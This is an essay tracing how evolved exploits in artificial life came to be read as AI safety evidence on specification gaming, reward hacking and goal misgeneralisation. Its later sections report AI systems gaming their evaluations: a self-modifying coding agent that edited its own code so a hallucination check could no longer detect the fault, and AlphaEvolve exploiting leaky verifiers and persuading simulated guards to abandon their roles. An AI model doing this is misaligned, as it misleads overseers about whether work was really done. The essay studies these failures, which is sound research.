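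Ray designed Tierra to produce parasites and the like, so she treats his biological names for them as descriptions of what he intended from the start, not as added decoration. She thinks Richard Dawkins did add something like decoration in *The Selfish Gene*, where he gave human motives to genes that nobody had designed. The designer is therefore present throughout Ray's story, even though it appears to be about creatures acting on their own.

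Hayles also sees a political advantage in claiming that the programs are alive. If Tierra is only a simulation, a critic can dismiss any result as an artefact of how Ray wrote it, but living creatures are worth studying whether or not anything similar happens in nature. Her point also applies to exploits, because a quirk of the software is an error in a model of nature, but someone who regards the software as a living world can record it as natural history.

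The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute, where he interviewed Ray, Langton, John Holland and others. Hayles quotes his summary of what many of them meant by a "world": a complete and closed system in which simple laws support more complicated phenomena that cannot simply be derived from them. Some of them thought the real world was also mathematical in essence, or made of information. To them, a program that produced complex behaviour from simple rules was no less real than the world outside.

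In *The Darwin Machine*, an essay on artificial life and interactive art, Penny (1996) reports that Helmreich described the researchers as mostly straight white men between thirty and forty, atheist or agnostic but from Jewish or Christian backgrounds. Helmreich also quoted Ray as saying, "I'm omniscient to the physics of the world I create", and noted the similarity to an all-knowing creator. Penny takes the remark as evidence that researchers presented their own assumptions as axioms.

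Ray's remark accurately describes the rules of Tierra, but not what evolved under them. A critic can fairly object when someone describes the results as if nobody had chosen the rules.

Responses from within the field varied. Hayles reports that administrators at the Santa Fe Institute withdrew an early version of Helmreich's study that the institute had issued as a working paper. They objected that it was unscientific and misrepresented the institute's research. Hayles thinks they were offended by remarks such as one comparing the belief that programs are alive to the beliefs of the Trobriand Islanders. But one of Helmreich's interviewees largely agreed with the critics, and said of the claim that programs are alive, "It's not the system, it's the observer." Levy quotes a similar admission from Ray: "What we see is what we know." Ray meant that an ecologist looking at Tierra would recognise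 parasites long before noticing anything peculiar to digital life.

Penny complains that artificial life researchers, like those in most advanced technical research, hardly mention possible uses of their technology. This criticism doesn't fit Ray's proposed reserve for digital organisms, which Penny discusses in the same passage. Ray's written proposal has a section on harvesting the programs and suggests selling them as agents that navigate the network.

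Neither Hayles nor Penny warns that a program might do harm by pursuing a badly stated goal. Hayles fears the idea that people and computers are both essentially information processors. Anyone who accepts it will probably conclude that faster machines must replace us, as the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted, and she wants readers to reject the premise. Still, her argument about language suggests a practical lesson about describing exploits. If Sims had said only that his creatures cheated, they would have seemed at fault. Saying that he had started the clock before they fell over would have shown which rule he needed to change.

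### A bridge nobody would want to cross

Engineers had a more immediate problem because they had to sell what they evolved. Ronald and Sipper open their 2000 paper with a picture of a bridge that Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack had evolved. They think readers would not entrust their "one and only living body" to it.

Ronald and Sipper describe the bridge as structurally stable, but say it frightened people because it had no recognisable pillars, arches or cables. They compare this to the way people judge unfamiliar food, or wonder whether two engines are enough for an airliner. They don't discuss the possibility that the bridge scored well through an error in the calculation of its loads, which would have made it an evolved exploit and given people a much better reason to distrust it.

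They distinguish three degrees of surprise. Classical engineers aim for "unsurprise". In their example, an engineer plans a motel from prefabricated rooms. If the client wants a few more rooms, the engineer makes one wing longer and recalculates the cost. The engineer can predict from established theory how the finished building will behave.

"Unsurprising surprise" stays within limits that people expect, and Ronald and Sipper liken it to planning your own surprise birthday party. "Surprising surprise" leaves people utterly taken aback. Engineers who use neural networks or evolution have to accept the first kind, because they know the method often works but cannot fully explain how a particular result does its job.

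Another invented story illustrates the danger. After several intruders get into a town hall, the mayor asks an engineer for a scanner that recognises the faces of known troublemakers. The engineer trains a neural network that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory, and the mayor is ready to buy it. On its first day at the town hall, the scanner recognises 2.3 per cent.

The engineer eventually finds out that the lighting is different. This explains the failure in an observer's terms, but not in terms of the network's artificial neurons and their connection strengths, so the engineer has no particular part to repair and can only retrain the network on location. This gap between the language of design and the language of observation makes the network hard to fix, and it is also what made a system surprising in Ronald and Sipper's 1999 test for emergence.

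In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) replace the scanner with an evolved robot that clears litter from an office at night. It collects 72 per cent of the items on the floor, and the company president is delighted. The engineer drinks champagne and watches the robot's strange routes in amazement, unable to explain them fully. Nothing goes wrong in this version, but the engineer would have to evolve the robot again if the company moved to a different office.

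Whether surprising surprise was welcome depended on the project. In engineering, Ronald and Sipper wrote, it is "almost invariably a nasty surprise", such as a network that performs badly or a bridge that collapses. In strong artificial life it was the aim, because an entirely new form of life would have to amaze people. Researchers who explore loosely defined problems fall in between. They want to discover new things, but from a comfortable position that a totally bewildering result would take away.

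### What a test can catch

Ronald and Sipper distinguished the problems that emergence causes for engineers from those it causes for customers. An engineer may have to run an evolutionary algorithm many times and adjust it by hand, and may still get nothing for the money. But when such an algorithm is used to pack goods, the customer gets an arrangement that anyone can check by looking. By contrast, a program that shares work among web servers may be well made and still fail suddenly under a heavy load.

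A product that gave customers trouble could be expensive for its maker. Ronald and Sipper mention the Apple Newton, a hand-held computer whose handwriting recognition was ridiculed across the United States in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. They also discuss anti-lock car brakes, which would benefit from the most advanced control methods but expose the maker to lawsuits if they fail.

Their remedy was very rigorous testing. Engineers using classical methods know the conditions in which the theory holds, but they have no equivalent knowledge for an evolved controller or a neural network. They proposed that if a product contained any technology that passed their emergence test, the company should stringently review its testing before approving it for sale. This might at least prevent embarrassment, and in some cases save lives. They added in the 2001 paper that hard testing could make odd behaviour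 the engineer's problem again instead of the customer's, since the engineer would discover it first.

This was sound advice, and it made surprise a reason for caution when many colleagues saw it as a sign of success. But the scanner had already passed a laboratory test with 98.5 per cent, and more trials there would have given the same result. Reviewers would have had to ask whether the test conditions resembled those in the town hall.

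A test can also have the same fault as the score. Suppose the engineer had evolved the litter robot by scoring it on the number of times it picked something up. A robot could score very well by dropping and picking up the same can all night, and it would pass a test that also counted pick-ups, however many nights the test lasted. Charles Ofria's organisms had even evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. Ronald and Sipper's examples do not include a machine that succeeds at the wrong thing.

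### Wiener's bottle factory

Forty years earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had worried about that possibility. He was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) begins *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought this belief, which resembles Ada Lovelace's, led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

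His evidence came from programs that learned to play checkers. The simplest game programs gave fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces gained, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After ten to twenty hours of play, the learning programs could beat the people who had written them.

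Wiener expected someone to use a learning machine to decide when to launch weapons. The machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

He gave a less alarming example in which a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the factory sells a million bottles a month and the program raises output to three million, twelve million bottles will be unsold after half a year, though the productivity figures will look excellent throughout.

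Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. His son is then killed by machinery at a factory, and the company sends £200 as consolation. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He limited this famous sentence to cases where people can't effectively interfere once the machine has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably for them to get the information they need in time. An off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it. He compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they can't sense the position of their bodies.

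The following table sets his warning beside the others.

| Example | Does the machine do what its makers asked? | What goes wrong | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald and Sipper's scanner | No | It fails in different lighting | Stringent testing |
| Evolving programs on real computers | Yes | They spread to other people's machines | A simulated computer |
| Farmer and Belin's war machines | Yes | Their makers cannot dismantle them | Treaties |
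| Wiener's bottle factory | Yes | The request leaves out what the owner needs | Making sure of the purpose before starting |

Sims' falling towers are the same kind of case as Wiener's bottle factory, because Sims' score left out what he meant by walking. But they did not meet Wiener's condition about speed. Sims had time to change the rules before the next run, and an experimenter who can always do this has a reason to find the mistake funny.

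### How close did anyone come?

Wiener made the general argument decades before Sims' experiments. People who knew the experiments came close to making it too, in several different ways.

Ronald and Sipper asked why engineers, who want to abolish surprise, should use emergent methods at all. They answered that people increasingly want things from machines that they cannot specify and can only recognise when they see them, so any solution will be surprising. In 2001 they called the resulting reliability problems unavoidable. Wiener would have added that a machine still has to be given some objective, and that it will pursue it whether or not it matches what people want.

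Their framework made this step hard to see. They were studying the gap between design and observation, but as they noted, researchers usually write the fitness function in the language of observation. "Picks up many items" and "leaves the floor clean" are both in that language, so the difference between them falls outside the gap. They ended the 2000 paper with lines from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* about a possible malfunction in the computer HAL 9000. This fits their concern with machines that go wrong, whereas a bottle factory that maximises production is working perfectly.

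Ray saw that people might be unable to state in advance what they wanted, and he treated this as a reason to use natural selection. When somebody asked how he would check evolved software, he compared it to a puppy raised as a guard dog. The owner can't inspect its neural circuits or genes, but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Ray thought checking how evolved software performed should be just as straightforward, though he ruled out evolved software for accounting and other work that needs exact calculation. But his confidence assumes that the test covers what matters, and a program can pass a test without doing its job.

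Farmer and Belin thought harder about capable machines than the other researchers in the field whose warnings appear above. They wrote that people would at first shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms, and that the organisms might turn out cold and malevolent if their creators failed. This is close to a worry about wrong goals, but in the case they describe in detail, the drives are dangerous because governments want weapons, not because someone with a harmless purpose has stated it badly. They also listed "goal-seeking" behaviour among the abilities that computer programs still needed to cope with ill-specified environments.

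Researchers who had encountered exploits themselves drew more practical general lessons. Sims warned about any bug in a physics simulator that evolving creatures could exploit, and Robert Feldt turned a similar experience into a method for testing software. Neither extended the point in these papers to machines more capable than their own.

Wiener warned about powerful machines with the wrong purpose, and artificial life researchers had examples of evolution succeeding at the wrong task, but none of these writers used the examples to support the warning. Others may have done so before 2015, especially people writing about the risks of AI, who had more reason to because their concerns overlapped with Wiener's. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out this overlap.

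## Why did AI safety researchers read the same results as warnings?

People who write about the risks of AI began collecting evolved exploits, and similar results from other learning programs, in the mid-2010s. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong started a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, to get readers thinking about how AI systems could misbehave. One of his examples was a program trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in tiny circles near the start. Another was a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stayed beside the ball and vibrated.

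Armstrong's post included no virtual creatures. A reader partly relying on memory brought up Karl Sims' falling towers in the comments, and another comment mentioned Katherine Hayles's essay. Readers also challenged some of the post's examples. The "super weapons" that an AI had supposedly designed in a video game came from a networking bug. Several people doubted the famous story of a neural network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks.

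A year later, the evolved radio appeared in a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper set superintelligent machines aside and covered accidents with ordinary machine learning. One of its five problems was reward hacking, which it illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Its real example from genetic algorithms was Paul Layzell's circuit, which was supposed to keep time and became a radio. Bird and Layzell had used the circuit to explain how new senses evolve, but *Concrete Problems* mentioned it in only one clause, as an example of reward hacking.

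Several collections followed. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) covered unexpected solutions "whether due to goal misspecification or successful optimization", so an entry was not necessarily a fault. When Lehman and colleagues published their anecdotes of digital evolution, Armstrong wrote a second post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, which presented the anecdotes as ways that existing programs "already (mis)behave". He contrasted them with theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence.

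Victoria Krakovna then merged the scattered lists into one, *Specification Gaming Examples*. In her post *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she counts "evolutionary algorithms gaming the fitness function" as specification gaming, but limits the term to clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. One reader later called such examples a valuable "proof of concept" for explaining safety problems. A copy of the list saved in 2024 has 62 entries. About 25 involve evolution, and 14 of those cite Lehman and colleagues.

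| Work | Evolved cases | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* | Sims' falling creatures, in a comment | "behaving badly" |
| Amodei and colleagues | The evolved radio | "unexpected but formally correct solutions" |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | About 25, five of them from Sims or Krcah and other builders of virtual creatures by way of Lehman and colleagues | "exploit", "gaming" |
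| Krakovna and colleagues | A simulated walker that hooks its legs together and slides | "the flip side of AI ingenuity" |

Some cases changed their meaning when they went onto the list. Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is there because it exploited peculiarities of the hardware. But it did the task Thompson had set, and he had wanted evolution to use such effects, so it doesn't fit the list's definition. The entry "Indolent Cannibals" comes from Larry Yaeger's artificial life simulation PolyWorld. Creatures needed energy to survive but spent none on giving birth, and one species evolved to sit around mating and eating its children. The entry mentions no goal of Yaeger's that these creatures failed to meet. If they were gaming a specification, the parasites in Tierra probably were too, but those are not on the list. Most of the other evolved entries do fit the definition.

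### From evolved exploits to misaligned optimisation

Amodei and colleagues and, four years later, Krakovna and colleagues supplied the parts of an argument that leads from these cases to a general danger:

1. Search keeps whatever scores well, however it gets the score.
2. The score differs from what its designers want.
3. A stronger search finds more of the difference.
4. When people give the resulting systems more to do and supervise them less, each failure costs more.

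Evolved exploits are strong evidence for the first two steps. In Sims' simulator, a tower that fell over outscored a walker because creatures were selected only for speed. Researchers who knew their subject got similar results in many laboratories.

Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives have general causes, and several of these fit the evolved cases, which suggests that the cases are more than unrelated mistakes by individual designers. A designer may observe the goal only in part, as Layzell did when his equipment sampled each circuit's output for two milliseconds. A complicated system has more bugs to exploit, like the one in Sims' collision routine. A program may also be able to tamper with whatever calculates its reward, as when an evolved repair deleted the files of correct answers. And a measure that usually goes along with success, as speed over the ground does with walking,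 may stop doing so once somebody optimises it, which economists call Goodhart's law.

Krakovna and colleagues compare two learning algorithms given the same slightly faulty specification. The better algorithm might find an intricate solution far from what the designer meant. The poorer one might miss that solution and end up closer to the intended result. Correct specification would therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

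Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that outscores every honest solution. A search that tries 100 candidates at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the bug. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The stronger search is also better at finding honest solutions, but the bug still outscores them all.

The evolved cases are only weak evidence for this step, because researchers seldom ran a strong search and a weak one on the same faulty score. Many exploits needed hardly any search. Robert Feldt's overflowing brake programs appeared almost at once, and making a tower taller takes fewer lucky mutations than evolving a gait. An exploit that turns up in every run is also easier to catch during development than one that turns up in one run in ten, provided somebody can recognise it.

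Evolved exploits give the fourth step almost no support, because they usually stayed in a simulator or on a laboratory bench. Amodei and colleagues instead relied on trends, expecting learning programs to interact more closely with their environments and become more complex and autonomous. A speech recogniser that gives its output to a person can do only limited harm, but a system that runs an industrial process may do harm that people can't correct in time. Wiener also worried about a machine's purpose when people couldn't correct the harm in time.

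### Does a falling tower prove anything about dangerous machines?

A falling tower has no goal of its own and does not know that it has a score. The four steps require neither a goal nor that knowledge, because selection does the optimising. Selection can produce a harmful controller with no more purpose than the tower has.

The objection does limit what the comparison can show. Once Sims let his creatures settle before he started timing them, the towers lost their advantage, and they had no way to resist or evade the new rule. A warning that machines will resist correction therefore needs other evidence, or an argument about what more capable systems would do.

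People also noticed and patched most of the known exploits. Amodei and colleagues concede that such problems may not occur in simple systems, or that designers can correct them "without too much harm". Their example is an advertising system with a broken feedback loop, which costs its owner some revenue until somebody replaces it. But they add that exploits often go unnoticed in larger systems, and that a program that has found an easy source of reward will tend to keep using it. The record of exploits can't show how many go unnoticed, because it includes only those that somebody saw.

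Joel Lehman, who led the 2018 collection, points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) that researchers in evolutionary robotics usually build sparse, closed worlds. A simulated robot drives around an enclosure that contains only walls and whatever the task requires, so there is no vase for it to break on the way to its destination. The exploits were harmless partly because they happened in such worlds, and a robot with the same fault might do damage in an office.

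Lehman adds that in a simulator, patching a score after each new exploit wastes only time and computing power. Someone who evolves a robot among people has less freedom to get the first few versions wrong.

A third objection is that some cases, like Sims' grasshoppers, depended on simulator bugs that don't exist in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues agree that these cases may seem merely amusing, but they blame the designer's false assumptions about the simulator. They imagine a system for optimising road traffic whose designers assumed, without thinking about it, that the car-routing software has no security holes. A capable enough system might find one. This is a good reply for software, which has bugs outside simulators too, but it is less convincing for physics, because a real robot can't gain energy from a rounding error.

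### A bad score and a wrong goal

In all these cases, either the score or the program that calculated it was wrong. A system may also learn the wrong thing from a correct score. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish this problem, goal misgeneralisation, from specification gaming. Four of the seven researchers, including Krakovna, had worked on the 2020 essay about specification gaming.

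A variation on Sims' light-following creatures shows the difference. Suppose he had scored them on how close they got to the light, which was what he wanted, but had always put the light to the north. A creature that just swam north would get a perfect score. If he then moved the light to the south, the creature would swim away from it as skilfully as before. Rewriting the score would not help, because the score was right. Sims would have to move the light around during the trials.

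Sims' actual light-followers sometimes failed to turn when the light was in certain places. That is ordinary incompetence, whereas the hypothetical north-swimmer uses its skill for the wrong purpose. Whether such a simple creature has a "goal" is debatable, but the word fits a system that can plan several ways of getting north better.

The distinction matters because anyone watching the training can see a tower fall, while the north-swimmer behaves perfectly until its circumstances change. Evolved exploits are therefore good examples of specification gaming, but learned goals are a separate problem, and Sims' towers give little support to the argument that an AI system will learn the wrong one.

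### Creativity and control

Some researchers hold both readings at once. In a 2019 chapter, Lehman still called the stories "illuminating (and funny)", but he also used the falling towers as his representative case of reward hacking and wrote that his own field had probably underrated the problem. He wrote that experimenters often left bad fitness functions out of their papers because they regarded them as their own failures.

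Lehman also thought that evolution's creativity could help with safety. An algorithm that collects many different high-scoring results can collect many ways to make another system fail. He cited an experiment in which evolution produced a varied set of images that a neural network confidently misidentified. The researchers wanted these exploits, much as Feldt later wanted searches that found faults in software.

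Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, took up the harder case of searches without a fixed target. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including the unspoken wish that it does no harm.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures that actually drive the search.
- The agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

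Sims had a goal and a fitness measure, and his towers evolved because the two differed. In Tierra, Thomas Ray hoped for a rich ecology, but his creatures were only under pressure to survive and replicate. Someone who uses open-ended search to create intelligence relies on a similarly indirect connection between what they want and what the search selects for. Ecoffet and colleagues compare them to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but does not choose the products. They suggest that such a search may be harder to control than one with a direct objective.

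Ecoffet and colleagues use human beings as an example of the third kind of difference. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but people pursue substitutes such as food and sex, which led to reproduction more reliably before contraception. Much AI safety research treats such differences as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this one also let people question their desires and care about justice, art and knowledge, and they suggest that it may sometimes be desirable for evolved agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

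The comparison is less reassuring than it first appears, because people who approve of what humanity did with its freedom are judging by human values. If somebody had set up evolution to maximise reproduction, contraception would be a serious failure. AI systems that outgrew their incentives might likewise end up with values that only they approve of. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise this problem and ask whether morality is objective enough for different kinds of agent to discover it by reasoning.

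Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in about thirty generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads brought to Australia to eat pests failed to control them and devastated wildlife. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore recommend running experiments rather than stating rules with confidence. One experiment is to stop a run, restart many copies of it with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. Another is to test whether novelty search can find many new behaviours without ever crashing a robot into a wall, even though it rewards a first crash for being new.

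*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes a firmer position. It treats alignment as a different problem when a system has no fixed objective, because designers usually align systems by improving their objectives. Guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes, so someone has to keep updating it. Ray encountered a mild version of this problem when he switched off mutation and his creatures kept evolving.

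### Exploits in searches that use language models

Since 2025, researchers have reported exploits from a new kind of evolution, in which a large language model writes the variations. Random mutation changes a bit or a number regardless of the effect, whereas a language model can analyze why a program scored badly and propose a sensible change.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues used this method to evolve coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. Each agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which the system tests. Weaker agents stay in an archive because they may be useful later, an idea from research on open-ended evolution. One of the researchers is Jeff Clune, who also worked on the 2018 collection and the 2020 paper on control. Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems,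 rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its working text got very long, the model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a program and made up the results. The researchers tested each new agent on three tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not inventing any tool use. If it invented none, it could earn a second point for using its tools properly. The final score was the average across the tasks, with a maximum of 2.

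In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67 and made real progress, partly by removing invented results from its output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had changed its own code so that the test could no longer detect the fault, instead of solving the problem. Anyone choosing by score alone would have picked Agent 114 over Agent 96.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents after finding that such results were more frequent when it was visible. They call the result "objective hacking", connect it with reward hacking and Goodhart's law, and print the change that agent 114 made. In their discussion of safety, they warn that a self-improving system could amplify a fault over many generations if its tests leave out something people care about. Hiding the code did not prevent objective hacking in this case, but one run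 with three tasks is too little to estimate how often it happens.

The mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, describe its exploits more lightly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a set of 67 problems, the system matched the best known solutions to most and improved on several. The paper also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve took advantage of the way the mathematicians had set up a problem instead of solving it.

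One source of trouble was what they call a leaky verifier. A problem may require a function that is never negative, but a computer can check it at only so many points. Suppose it checks the whole numbers. The function

*f*(*x*) = −sin²(π*x*)

equals zero at every whole number and passes, although it is negative everywhere else. A person would be unlikely to propose this function by accident. A search that gains from negative values between the checkpoints has every reason to find something like it.

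Two further cases come from a "bonus" section on evolving programs that question a language model. In the first, a cheap model had access to a hidden mathematical function and was supposed to answer simple questions about it without revealing it. Programs evolved to ask questions that made the model reveal the function, and the best ones then got faster at this. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model to "yes" and "no", and counted any other answer as "yes". This closed the loophole, but the model still got many answers wrong, and the final program was less reliable than they had hoped.

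The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards: one who always lies, one who always tells the truth, and one who tells the truth only on a certain subject. Three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, so a random choice would earn $70 on average. The program could ask two questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards mishandled its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's model then wrote that it would attack the simulation instead of playing within the puzzle's rules, and the programs began trying to persuade the guards to abandon their roles. The last version won $110 in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

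Georgiev and colleagues tell this as a funny story and end it with a joke about one of the program's spare questions. The story would have suited the 2018 collection, but the source of variation is new. Mutation in Sims' simulator produced towers blindly, whereas here a language model described the loophole before exploiting it. This makes it harder to reply that the exploit involved no understanding, even if the system's only standing objective was to win the money, as the researchers had told it to.

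In their conclusions, Georgiev and colleagues treat cheating as a practical matter and call for carefully designed evaluations. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives mathematicians the job of writing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpreting the constructions AlphaEvolve finds, and proving the general result. Mathematics suits this arrangement because a person can often check a construction without trusting the score used to find it.

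Safety researchers have started to study how learning to exploit a score changes a system. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models that learned to reward hack in training also became more misaligned on other evaluations, and that this increase began when the hacking did. Models that never learned to hack did not become more misaligned.

How the training prompts described hacking made a large difference. Some models were trained with prompts that presented it as compatible with good behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. Their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to teach models the same idea beforehand by training them on invented documents. These models stated the belief when asked directly and held to it in debate, but it did not protect them from becoming misaligned.

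The timing alone leaves room for other explanations, since the runs in which models learned to hack may have differed in other ways. The inoculated models are better evidence, because they also learned to hack but the problem did not spread to their other behaviour. What a model learns from an exploit therefore seems to depend on how its training frames the act. Sims' towers could not have shown this effect, because they had no behaviour outside a ten-second trial. These experiments provide some of the evidence that evolved exploits could not, because they connect a badly written score with a change in how a system behaves elsewhere.
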